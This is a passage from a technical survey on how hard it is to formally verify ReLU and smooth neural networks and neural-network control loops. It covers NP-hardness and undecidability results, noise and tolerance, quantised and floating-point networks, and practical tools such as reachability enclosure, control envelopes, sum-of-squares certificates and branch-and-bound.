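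Froese and colleagues also show that checking networks with one input is W[t]-hard for every t when the parameter is the number of layers. If the usual beliefs about these classes are right, the running time of any checking algorithm must include the network's size raised to a power that depends on both the number of inputs and the number of layers.

### Narrow networks

The width of a network is the largest number of units in any hidden layer. Checking is easy when the width is 1. Each hidden layer then passes on a single number, and each ReLU can only replace part of that number's range with a constant. For example, ReLU(2 − ReLU(x)) is 2 for negative x, falls to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. However many layers the network has, its output is a piecewise affine function, with at most three pieces, of one weighted sum of the inputs.

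The complexity for width 2 is unknown, but Bournez and colleagues conjecture in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-hard. The number of pieces doesn't settle the question, because two units per layer are enough to produce a row of tents with exponentially many pieces. Hardness may be difficult to prove because folding uses both units and leaves none to record which clauses hold.

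Bournez and colleagues prove that checking a network of width 4 is NP-complete for ordinary pre-conditions. For width 3, they prove NP-completeness only when the inputs come from a discrete set of encodings, a restriction that summaries sometimes omit. An ordinary pre-condition also contains all the points between the encodings, and whether width 3 is enough for hardness in that case is open.

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of verification grows with depth, not width. This is a fair summary for networks with few inputs, but with many inputs, a single wide layer is enough to make verification hard.

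### Do small random changes make hard networks easy?

Soltanalian proved that small random changes to the weights don't make every hard network easy to check. There was reason to hope they would, because the reductions use carefully chosen weights, and a little noise would remove the difficulty if it depended on exact coincidences between them. Noise does have this effect on the simplex method for linear programs, which is slow on some specially constructed examples. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that slight random changes to any example make the method fast on average.

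The theorem rules out such a guarantee for exact ReLU verification. The theorem's noise model adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight and bias, and leaves the input box and output threshold unchanged. It then rounds each noisy number to a multiple of 2^(−B), where B is the bit length of the longest number in the instance, and clips it to [−2, 2].

Unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP efficiently, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, B and 1/σ for every original network. This is true even for σ = 2⁻¹¹, one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1 and at most three inputs per unit.

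For a formula with m clauses, the largest output is at least m/60 (about 0.017m) from the threshold. On average, the noise can move the output by at most about 0.009m at any point in the box.

The single-layer network of Sälzer and Lange has a gap of only 1, however large the formula is, so the same argument wouldn't work for it. Soltanalian illustrates the difference with networks of up to 128 blocks, each with three switches and eight clauses. When every block was unsolvable, the noise level at which a simple bound guaranteed the right answer half the time fell only from 0.00115 for one block to 0.00113 for 128. When only one block was unsolvable, it fell to 0.0000085.

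The answers were more robust than this bound suggests. At σ = 0.042, about 86 times the noise in the theorem, a single block kept its answer in 69.5% of cases, and a network of 128 blocks kept its answer in 99.1%. At σ = 0.063, the noise shifted the outputs systematically, and adding blocks no longer made the answers reliable. The theorem doesn't cover these noise levels, so larger changes to the weights might still make verification easier.

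| Restriction | Difficulty of checking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| fixed numbers of inputs and hidden layers | polynomial | Froese and colleagues |
| two-level lattice, fixed number of inputs | polynomial | Ferlez and Shoukry |
| one hidden layer, number of inputs as parameter | W[1]-hard | Froese and colleagues |
| one input, any depth | NP-complete | Bassan and colleagues, Froese and colleagues |
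| width 1 | polynomial | Bournez and colleagues |
| width 2 | open | Bournez and colleagues |
| width 3, encoded inputs only | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| width 4, all inputs in a box | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| noise with σ = 2⁻¹¹ on all weights | not polynomial on average, unless randomised algorithms solve NP | Soltanalian |

### Trained networks

None of these theorems shows whether trained networks are easier to check than the networks used in the proofs. Training might produce wide margins or regular structure that a verifier can use, but it could also produce many folds. Bournez and colleagues note that their worst-case analysis doesn't by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

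The number of unstable units, meaning those that can switch on or off within the input region, may explain why some networks are easier to check than others. If there are u of them, the layer-by-layer algorithm finds at most 2^u regions, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in u. With 20 unstable units, the algorithm solves at most about a million linear programs. No algorithm can be polynomial in both u and the size of the network unless P = NP, because u is never larger than the number of units.

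Bournez and colleagues list the complexity in terms of u, the number of unstable units, as an open problem. The 2^u bound is simple, so the interesting questions are probably how far it can be improved and whether u determines the running time in practice. The number of unstable units can't fully explain the difficulty, because a network with one input and a single hidden layer is easy to check even if all its units are unstable.

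### Non-expansive networks

A network is non-expansive if two outputs are never further apart than the inputs that produced them. This restriction doesn't make an exact check of a single pass any easier. Dividing a layer's weights and biases by a positive number c divides its outputs by c, since ReLU(z/c) = ReLU(z)/c. Any ReLU network can therefore be scaled down, layer by layer, until no layer expands distances. The answer to the check stays the same if the biases of later layers and the target region are scaled to match, so the problem remains NP-complete.

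Recognising non-expansive networks is also hard. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the largest factor by which a network can stretch distances is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and W[1]-hard when parameterised by the number of inputs. Engineers can avoid this computation by limiting each layer's weights during training.

The scaling trick fails in a loop, because the output becomes the next input and has to stay on the same scale. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability for non-expansive loops is easier than the NEXP-complete and undecidable problems they found for general loops, but they have no proof. Their simulation of Turing machines multiplies a coordinate by 4 whenever the tape moves. Two tapes that differ only in their hundredth symbol start about 4⁻¹⁰⁰ apart, and the loop has to increase that distance before it can react to the difference, which a non-expansive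 loop can't do. This limit is less of an obstacle for the counter programs of Schilling and Zimmermann, which store whole numbers and so start with values at least 1 apart. A proof would also have to exclude encodings of that kind.

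## Do error tolerances or finite-precision arithmetic make verification easier?

Error tolerances can make safety decidable if the plant's state stays in a bounded region, but they don't remove NP-hardness. With finite-precision arithmetic in the controller, checking the network is still NP-hard and the safety of the control loop is still undecidable.

### The objection from noise

Several of the undecidability proofs store an infinite tape in the digits of a real number, but no physical quantity has infinitely many meaningful digits. In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) describe a folklore conjecture that undecidability comes from extreme sensitivity to small disturbances and never occurs in real systems. The conjecture arose soon after the first undecidability proofs for hybrid systems.

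The base-4 tape encoding shows why people believed this. As Bournez and colleagues point out, each shift of the tape multiplies any error by 4. A 64-bit floating-point number between ½ and 1 can have a rounding error of 2⁻⁵⁴. After 26 shifts in the same direction, that error grows to ¼, which is as wide as the gap between the encodings of the two symbols. If the coordinate were instead a physical position on a one-metre track, changing the 17th symbol would move it by only about the diameter of an atom.

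But some of the proofs don't need this precision. The smooth map that Graça and colleagues built stores the tape in large whole numbers, so it can correct a small new error at every step. It needs unlimited space instead of unlimited precision. Noise can therefore make safety decidable only if the plant's state space is also bounded.

### Noise in a bounded region

Asarin and Bouajjani study piecewise affine maps on a bounded region, which include ReLU networks that run in a loop and stay inside a box. They add noise of size ε by allowing the next state to be any point within ε of the map's output. Some targets cannot be reached without noise but can be reached with any amount of noise, however small. A system is robust if it has no such targets, and they prove that reachability is decidable for robust systems.

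For a continuous map, two searches run in parallel are enough. One runs the exact system and stops if the system reaches the target. The other divides the region into small cells, finds which cells can follow which, and stops if no chain of cells leads from the start to the target. Otherwise, it repeats this with smaller cells. Moving from cell to cell is like adding noise of roughly the cells' size, so the second search succeeds if the target is unreachable under some small amount of noise.

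The loop x⁺ = x/2 on the interval from −1 to 1, starting at 1, goes through the states 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and never reaches 0. With cells of width w, the chains of cells extend down to −w. If the forbidden states are x ≤ −0.1, the loop can be proved safe with any w below 0.1. If they are x ≤ 0, the loop is still safe, but no cell width is small enough to prove it, because the slightest noise could push the state to 0. *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999), an early paper on this idea, dismisses such cases as practically uninteresting because they are safe only if there is no noise at all.

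Adding noise to the model doesn't make every case decidable, though. Asarin and Bouajjani also consider whether a system can reach its target under noise of every size. This question is undecidable too, but now an algorithm can confirm every "no" answer, though not every "yes". Their proof is easiest to follow for a Turing machine, where small noise changes the tape only far from the head. They modify a program so that it succeeds only when it reads a special symbol, which it never writes itself. If the original program halts, it visits only part of the tape, and noise beyond that part has no effect. If it runs forever and uses more and more tape, noise can place the symbol far away, and the head eventually finds it.

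It follows that no algorithm can always tell whether a case is robust. In a case that isn't robust, the exact system can't reach its target. Such an algorithm could therefore answer "no" for these cases and use the two searches for all the others. That would decide exact reachability, which is undecidable.

Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, define tolerance differently, counting a failure only if runs with slightly different timing also fail. Reachability is still undecidable for rectangular automata, because a program can use a bundle of similar runs in place of a single exactly timed run. The width of the bundle isn't fixed in advance, so longer computations can use narrower bundles. The two results are compatible because noise adds failures, whereas Henzinger and Raskin's tolerance only discards fragile ones. A loop that is safe only without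 noise is therefore still a hard case in their model.

The precision a robust system needs also affects how hard it is to check. Blanc (2023) proves in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* that reachability is in PSPACE if noise of size 2^(−q(n)) does not affect it, where q is a polynomial and n is the length of the input. There are exponentially many cells of that size, but each has a short label, so an algorithm can search for a chain of cells without storing them all. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the conditions for this bound, which include a Lipschitz update rule computable in polynomial time.

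### Choosing a tolerance in advance

An engineer usually doesn't know whether a loop is robust. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, get round this by fixing a tolerance δ. Their procedure takes a list of conditions that any failure would have to meet and relaxes each of them by δ, so that x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ. It then gives one of two answers:

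- unsat: no point meets the original conditions.
- δ-sat: some point meets the relaxed conditions.

When both statements are true, the procedure may give either answer. Suppose two aircraft fail the safety test if they come within 500 feet of each other, and the tolerance on that distance is 1 foot:

| Closest approach | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 490 ft | δ-sat |
| 500.5 ft | unsat or δ-sat |
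| 510 ft | unsat |

An "unsat" answer is an exact proof of safety, but a "δ-sat" answer may be a false alarm because it means only that the aircraft come within 501 feet. Allowing this imprecision guarantees that the procedure always stops, provided that all variables have bounded ranges.

The proof uses a finite grid. Suppose the conditions are equations of the form f(x) = 0.

1. Choose a grid so fine that moving from any point to a nearby grid point changes each f by less than δ/4.
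2. Compute each f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. Look for a grid point where all the computed values are smaller than δ/2 in size.

If there is such a point, the true values there are below 5δ/8, so it meets the relaxed conditions. If there isn't, then at each grid point some f has absolute value at least 3δ/8. That absolute value shrinks by less than δ/4 between the grid point and the points near it, so f is not zero at any of them, and the original equations have no common solution.

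This works for every function that a computer can evaluate to any precision, including sines, exponentials and the solutions of Lipschitz differential equations. It also covers the plant x' = c from the section on bounded horizons, where all positive states are forbidden and c is positive only if a given program halts. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because the procedure can answer "δ-sat" whether or not the program halts. The plant starts at 0, which is already within δ of a forbidden state.

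A full grid is far too large in practice, so solvers narrow down boxes, which give a range for each variable. If x = y², x is between 1 and 2, and y is between 0 and 4, a solver can discard all y above 2, since y² would exceed 4 and x is at most 2. When it can't discard anything else, it splits the box in two. Gao and colleagues prove that this method gives correct answers for a suitable box size if the discarding step never enlarges a box, never removes a solution, and keeps a box only if interval arithmetic does not rule out a solution there.

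Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, apply the idea to control loops with limits on time and on the number of jumps. They argue that a loop should count as unsafe if small disturbances can make it unsafe. This argument is reasonable if δ corresponds to disturbances that can happen, but δ applies to the formulas, including those for the plant's motion and jumps. Writing 1000x = 0 instead of x = 0 makes the same δ a thousand times stricter, so engineers have to choose units and tolerances together.

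### Stopping on every robust case

Stefan Ratschan's algorithm for nonlinear hybrid systems doesn't need a δ. It always gives exact answers, but it may run forever. A system is robust if changing it slightly doesn't change whether it is safe. The version in *Safety Verification of Non-linear Hybrid Systems Is Quasi-Semidecidable* (Ratschan, 2010) stops on every robust system that is safe, and *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* (2014) extends this to robust systems that are unsafe.

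Ratschan (2017) argues in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the guarantee covers the cases that matter, since engineers usually design systems to be robust. However, if a verifier is still running after a week, the engineer can't tell whether the design is fragile or just complicated.

A solver can replace the equation f = 0 with the inequalities f ≤ 0 and −f ≤ 0, but a slight change to one of them may leave no solution. In that case the problem isn't robust even though it has a solution, and the algorithm may never stop. Ratschan notes that engineers can often accept a small tolerance on the equation instead, and that direct methods exist for some classes of equations.

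With a bounded horizon, safety often implies robust safety. If the failure conditions are continuous and include their boundaries, and the variables have bounded ranges, then a safe loop misses failure by some positive margin. A verifier that halves δ after every "δ-sat" result will eventually prove such a loop safe. With an unbounded horizon, the margin can shrink toward zero, as in the loop x⁺ = x/2.

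Logical proofs can replace the numerical search. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) proves that a search through formal proofs can decide all robust reachability properties of differential equations, and all robust safety properties up to a time limit. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives a proof system that can prove every robust reachability property of a hybrid system, and engineers who use it don't have to track numerical errors by hand.

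### Tolerance and NP-hardness

Tolerance helps much less with checking a single pass through a network. Gao, Avigad and Clarke show that their problem is NP-complete for formulas with polynomials, exponentials and sines, and can be PSPACE-complete for formulas with Lipschitz differential equations. The check stays hard because even a rough estimate of the largest output of Sälzer and Lange's single-layer network is enough to tell whether the 3-SAT formula encoded in it has a solution.

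Bournez and colleagues prove that narrow networks with smooth units are hard to check as well. Their version of the problem has two kinds of instance:

- "yes": some allowed input gives an output within δ of the target.
- "no": every allowed input gives an output more than 2δ from the target.

An algorithm may give any answer in the cases in between. The problem is still NP-complete for networks with at most six units per layer and with tanh, sigmoid, GELU or any of several other common smooth activation functions.

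The proof constructs a smooth network that imitates the width-4 ReLU network simulating a Turing machine. Four units carry the ReLU network's four values forward, and two more approximate a ReLU. A smooth unit can copy a number almost exactly because its graph is nearly straight over a short interval. For example, 100·tanh(z/100) is about 0.99997 when z = 1, and replacing both 100s with a larger number makes the copy more accurate. The total error stays below δ/4, which is too small to turn a "yes" into a "no".

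Allowing a tolerance only on the final output doesn't make verification decidable either. In the counter-machine loop of Schilling and Zimmermann, the line number p eventually reaches k − 1 if the program halts and never exceeds k − 2 if it doesn't, so an algorithm that estimated the largest p to within 0.4 would solve the halting problem. Bournez and colleagues prove a similar result for networks whose state stays in a bounded cube, with any error below ¼. This doesn't contradict the theorem about robust systems, because every step of the loop is still exact.

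### Exact answers for sigmoid networks

It isn't known whether the exact question is decidable for networks with sigmoid units. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) shows that it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture says that if n complex numbers have no linear relation with rational coefficients, then some n of those numbers and their exponentials have no polynomial relation with rational coefficients. Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm relies on the conjecture to determine when an expression with exponentials is exactly zero.

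Ivanov and colleagues also prove, without the conjecture, that the question is decidable for one hidden layer. They assume that exp(b) is rational for every bias b, and they make a similar assumption about the limits on the inputs. They call their assumptions mild, but the first excludes every rational bias except 0, because exp(b) is irrational for every nonzero rational b.

A different argument covers ordinary rational numbers. Take one input y between 0 and 1 and a unit that computes the sigmoid of y + ½. Let Y = exp(y) and t = exp(½). The unit's output is then

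1/(1 + 1/(tY)), with 1 ≤ Y ≤ t².

The exponentials have disappeared, and Tarski's method can eliminate Y, leaving polynomial conditions on t. Charles Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental, meaning that it isn't a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. Since t is the square root of e, it is transcendental too. Each remaining polynomial is zero at t only if all its coefficients are zero, so computing enough digits settles each condition. The same substitution works for a single hidden layer with any number of inputs and units if the weights, biases and input limits are rational.

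This approach fails with a second hidden layer, because the inputs to that layer's exponentials are themselves fractions that contain exponentials. Allowing a tolerance avoids the difficulty. Ivanov and colleagues point out that checking sigmoid networks is decidable in the sense of Gao, Avigad and Clarke, which allows such a tolerance, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true.

### Networks with rounded numbers

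A network on a real computer has finitely many possible inputs, so checking it is decidable in principle. But five 32-bit inputs allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, study how hard verification is for quantised networks, which use numbers with a limited number of bits.

Checking a quantised network is NP-complete. The 3-SAT reduction still works after rounding because its weights can be simple numbers such as 0, ½ and 1, and the arithmetic needs only enough bits to count the clauses. Membership in NP is easier to prove than for real numbers, because the violating input has few bits.

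Verification can become harder if the problem specifies the number of bits separately, as when an engineer receives a network with exact weights and wants to run it at a chosen precision. A precision of one million bits takes only seven digits to write down, but an input at that precision is a million bits long, too long to count as short evidence. The difficulty also depends on whether the engineer states the property as a linear specification, which is the usual list of inequalities, or as a bit-vector specification, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs.

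| Setting | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate precision, fixed-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate precision, floating-point with fixed exponent size | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate precision, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

Alsmann and colleagues show that quantisation makes verification harder only when the input uses bit-vector specifications and gives the precision as a separate number. Many readers of the PSPACE-hardness results, which Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021, had wrongly concluded that quantisation itself makes verification harder.

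The proof that polynomial memory is enough in the fixed-point case uses an automaton that reads the numbers one bit at a time and stores only the carries, the rounding information and which ReLUs are on. Floating-point numbers must be aligned before they are added, and if their exponents differ greatly, the automaton may have to store an enormous number of bits. Whether polynomial memory is enough for general floating-point numbers is still open.

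The proof for linear specifications with a separate precision is less convincing. It assumes that rounding the network takes polynomial time, but rounding ⅓ to 1,000,000 binary places produces a million bits, even though the precision takes only seven digits to write. This gap doesn't affect networks that are already quantised, as controllers running on known hardware usually are.

### Why a proof about real numbers can fail for the program

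Most network verifiers treat weights and outputs as real numbers, while the controller runs floating-point code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, explain how the two can differ. Every operation may round its result, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0,

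because numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 disappears. Two computers can therefore run the same network and get different outputs if their software adds the terms in a different order.

Rounding can also destroy a property that a proof relies on. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Manino and colleagues report that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs from network verifiers.

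A proof over the real numbers still holds for the program if the proof's margin is larger than the effect of rounding. Suppose a verifier proves that one ACAS Xu score is always at least 0.01 below the others in some region, and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes each score by at most 0.001. In the program, that score is still at least 0.008 below the others, so the program chooses the same command. Near a tie between two scores, the margin is too small, and the program may choose a different command from the network in the proof.

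The alternative is to verify the code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference. The tools have, however, improved over the years.

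### A finite controller with a continuous plant

A digital controller has finitely many states because its memory is finite, but the plant it controls has a continuous range of states. Limiting the controller's precision therefore doesn't make the combined system finite, and the plant's state can store information that doesn't fit in the controller's memory.

Safety over an unbounded horizon can be undecidable even when the controller has only a few bits of memory and does no real arithmetic. In the plant x⁺ = x + u, two coordinates can hold the counters of a two-counter machine. The controller stores only the current program line and reads one bit per counter, showing whether that counter is zero. When the program reaches its STOP line, the controller raises a third coordinate from 0 to 1, which is forbidden. The loop is therefore safe exactly when the machine never reaches STOP, which is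 undecidable in general because the counters in the plant can grow without limit.

Verification can still be undecidable when the plant stays in a bounded region, if its motion is exact. If each command makes the plant multiply or divide a coordinate by 4 and add a constant, the coordinate's base-4 digits can store the tape, and the controller needs to read only the symbol at the front. Noise does make a difference here, because it soon erases the distant symbols.

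Rounding the plant's state in a simulation makes the model finite, but it replaces the plant with a different system. A proof about the real plant has to cover all the states that round to each value, as the search through cells does.

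## What can verifiers still prove, and at what cost?

Verifiers can prove many particular loops safe, but the undecidability and NP-hardness results rule out a verifier that never calls an unsafe loop safe, reaches an answer on every loop, is fast, needs no human help and covers an unlimited horizon. Practical methods keep the first property, because a safety proof that may be wrong is of little use, and relax some of the others.

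| Method | What it can prove | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosing the reachable states | safety over a fixed horizon | an answer for every loop |
| Envelopes and invariants | safety forever | full automation, an answer for every loop |
| Sum-of-squares certificates | stability | an answer for every loop |
| Branch-and-bound | pre-conditions and post-conditions of one pass | speed in the worst case |

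### Enclosing the reachable states

Clavière and colleagues compute an over-approximation of the states that the ACAS Xu loop can reach within 20 seconds. Their program works with boxes, which give a range for each state variable, and pairs every box with the command currently in force. For each box, a one-second control step goes as follows:

1. The program solves the plant's differential equation numerically and adds a bound on the numerical error. This gives boxes that contain every state the plant can pass through during the second, and a tighter box for the end of the second.
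2. Interval arithmetic turns the box at the start of the second into ranges for the network's inputs. A tool called ReluVal then computes a range for each of the five scores.
3. The program lists every command whose score could be the lowest. If "no turn" scores between 0.1 and 0.3, "weak left" between 0.2 and 0.5, and the others above 0.4, the next command may be "no turn" or "weak left".
4. The program pairs the end box with each possible command and repeats the procedure for all the resulting pairs.

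If no box ever touches the collision circle and all of them eventually leave sensor range, the loop is safe until the encounter ends.

The number of boxes could grow fivefold at every step, so the program keeps at most five. When there are more, it merges the two closest boxes with the same command into the smallest box that contains both. The running time then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but merging adds states that the loop may never reach. For example, merging unit squares at opposite corners of a 3-by-3 square gives the whole 3-by-3 square, which increases the area from 2 to 9.

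A single starting box for ACAS Xu couldn't be proved safe, because the intruder starts on a circle around the ownship, and any box containing that circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft collide. Clavière and colleagues therefore divide the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the intruder's possible headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, for a total of 198,764 starting boxes. When the program can't prove a box safe, it splits the box into eight by halving both position coordinates and the heading, then tries again. It does this at most twice.

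The run took about 12 days on two 12-core processors and proved the loop safe for 90.3% of the starting positions and headings. That figure is not the probability that an encounter ends safely.

The other 9.7% have not been proved safe or unsafe. A box may overlap the collision circle only because the numerical error bounds, the network bounds or the merging added states that the loop never reaches. Proving a starting state unsafe requires an actual trajectory from it that ends in a collision, and Clavière and colleagues left the search for one to future work. More splitting would probably settle some of these cases, but it would take a lot of computation. The unproved states fill about 1.2 million boxes of the smallest size, and a third round of splitting would turn them into almost ten million.

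The proof was hardest for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right. For these encounters, the program proved about 75% of the starting states safe, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere, and took about 50 times as long. Clavière and colleagues suggest that these may be the most critical encounters. Another possible explanation is that several scores are close together there, which would make the loop harder to analyse but no more dangerous. Either way, engineers can use the map of proved states, for example by switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts outside those states.

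### Newer tools for control loops

An annual competition compares tools that verify whole loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools ran on the same hardware and attempted up to 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. The times below are for three of the tools:

| Loop | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
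|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | no answer | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no answer |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no answer |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | no answer | not listed | no answer |

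CORA settled 21 of its 23 listed instances, CROWN-Reach 21 of 22, and JuliaReach 15 of 17. Settling an instance means proving either that the loop meets its specification or that it doesn't. One of CORA's proofs, for a cart that balances a pole, covers only a starting region with 40% of the required width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the required volume.

No tool verified the docking spacecraft. Simulated flights look stable, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grows too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety condition, which is nonlinear because the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft.

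These high success rates are for small controllers, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, and often for very small starting regions. The benchmarks include VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, but not the related system ACAS Xu. The VerticalCAS starting region spans only four feet of relative altitude and four possible vertical speeds. CORA and CROWN-Reach take less than half a second for each case. If the pilot always responds in the way that brings the aircraft closest together, the loop is safe for only one of the four speeds.

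### Safety without a time limit

Enclosing the reachable states step by step normally can't prove that a system stays safe forever, because there are infinitely many steps. An inductive invariant, a set of safe states that the system starts in and can never leave, avoids this problem because checking it requires analyzing only one pass through the control loop.

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, takes such an invariant from existing work in control theory. It also needs a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state. The method first requires a proof, independent of the network, that every controller that obeys the envelope keeps the plant safe forever. Teuber and colleagues write this proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal system for proving statements about programs that interact with differential equations. The remaining step is to check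 that the network always chooses a permitted command when the state is in the invariant.

A simplified version of their cruise-control example shows how this works. A car follows another at a distance of p metres and closes in at v metres per second. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop closing in. The invariant is

p > v²/10.

Suppose the controller chooses an acceleration a once per second. As long as the car would still be closing in a second later, the envelope permits a if the car would then still have room to brake:

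p − v − a/2 > (v + a)²/10.

At p = 25 and v = 10, the envelope allows an acceleration of 1 m/s², because after one second the car has 14.5 metres left and needs 12.1 to stop. It doesn't allow 2 m/s², because the car would have 14 metres left and need 14.4. If the network's output stays within the envelope at every state in the invariant, the car never crashes, however long the trip is.

The check concerns one pass through the network, but ordinary verifiers can't do it because the conditions contain squares. Mosaic, the second method of Teuber and colleagues, divides the inputs into regions and replaces the curved boundaries with straight ones, chosen so that no real violation is missed. An ordinary verifier then looks for violations. Some may be false alarms caused by the straight boundaries, so Mosaic checks each one against the original conditions. Each violation comes with an activation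 pattern, and the network is affine wherever that pattern holds, so checking it needs only as many variables as the network has inputs. Mosaic is therefore sound and complete for the single-pass question.

Dividing up the conditions carefully produces far fewer queries. For the aircraft example, straightforward rewriting could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000. In the worst case, the running time is still exponential in the number of ReLUs and doubly exponential in the number of inputs.

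Teuber and colleagues applied both methods to a larger version of VerticalCAS, which has one network of 270 ReLUs for each previous advisory. The intruder flies level, and the check covers altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet. Two of the eight networks they checked, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend", passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, and listing all their violations took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one case the advisory was first to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

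The two positive results do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and even these two networks can give unsafe advice when the intruder may climb or descend.

None of this contradicts the undecidability of unbounded safety, because people supply the envelope and the invariant, and in any given format, some safe loops have no suitable invariant. The method is sound, meaning that a successful check implies safety, but it can fail on a safe loop even when a suitable invariant exists. Suppose a network breaks the cruise-control envelope only at p = 25 and v = 10, but the car always stays at least 40 metres behind. The loop is safe, but the check fails.

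### Sum-of-squares certificates

Korda's 2022 paper on neural-network loops proves stability without simulating the loop. It looks for a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number of at least 0 to every state x and satisfies

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −|x|²,

where x⁺ is the next state. Each step lowers V by at least |x|², and V can't fall below 0. The sum of |x|² over all steps is therefore at most V at the starting state, so x must approach 0.

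Korda's program searches for such a function among polynomials up to a chosen degree. It proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². Finding suitable coefficients is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which good solvers exist.

Take the loop x⁺ = y/2 with y = ReLU(x), and try V(x) = 4x²/3. The condition on V becomes

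V(x) − V(x⁺) − x² = (x² − y²)/3 ≥ 0.

A ReLU satisfies y(y − x) = 0 whether it is on or off, so x² − y² equals (x − y)² in both states. The left-hand side is therefore (x − y)²/3, which is a square, and this proves that the loop is stable.

A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety. Since V never increases, a loop that starts in the set of states with V ≤ c stays there. If every starting state has V ≤ c and every forbidden state has V > c, this set is an inductive invariant.

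If the program finds no certificate, the engineer can allow polynomials of higher degree, but the computation required grows steeply. With 100 variables, the central matrix in the semidefinite program has 101 rows for degree 2, 5,151 for degree 4 and 176,851 for degree 6. Even small networks have many variables, because the outputs of the hidden units are included.

No algorithm can compute, for every loop, a degree at which a certificate exists if the loop is stable. If one could, another algorithm could solve the semidefinite program exactly at that degree, using Tarski's method, and answer "stable" if it had a solution and "not stable" otherwise. This would decide global asymptotic stability, which contradicts Korda's undecidability theorem. So either some stable loops have no certificate of any degree, or no computable function bounds the required degree.

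In experiments the method did much better than this suggests. Korda generated random linear plants with random ReLU controllers, and the program found a certificate of the lowest degree for every stable loop. It took 1.2 seconds for a loop with 10 state variables and 100 hidden units, and 59 seconds with 500 units. However, the random plants may have been unusually easy. Korda scaled each plant so that, without the controller, every step would shrink the state, and then changed the coordinates to hide this. Each plant on its own therefore has a quadratic Lyapunov function.

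### Branch-and-bound

Most complete verifiers for a single pass through a ReLU network use branch-and-bound. They first compute a fast, loose bound on the output. If the bound doesn't prove the property, they split the problem into smaller cases with tighter bounds, often by treating one ReLU's on and off states separately.

Take again the function

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Its maximum is 2, but the triangle relaxation only proves that it is at most 3. To prove that f never exceeds 2.5, a verifier can split on the first unit:

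- If the first unit is off, it outputs 0, and the triangle for the second unit gives a bound of 2. This case is finished.
- If the first unit is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on the second unit. With both units on, f = 2x₁, which is at most 2. With only the first on, f = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

The proof needs three final cases instead of four because it doesn't have to split the second unit when the first is off. In a large network, a good bound early in the search can eliminate an enormous number of cases. The search always ends, since fixing every unit as on or off leaves a linear program. But if the bounds never rule anything out, the number of cases doubles with every unstable unit and reaches about 10³⁰ for 100 of them.

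Verifiers can also split the input region, which works well when the network has few inputs. Some borrow a technique from 3-SAT solvers. When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of unit states is impossible, it records the combination and avoids it in the rest of the search.

### Current results for single networks

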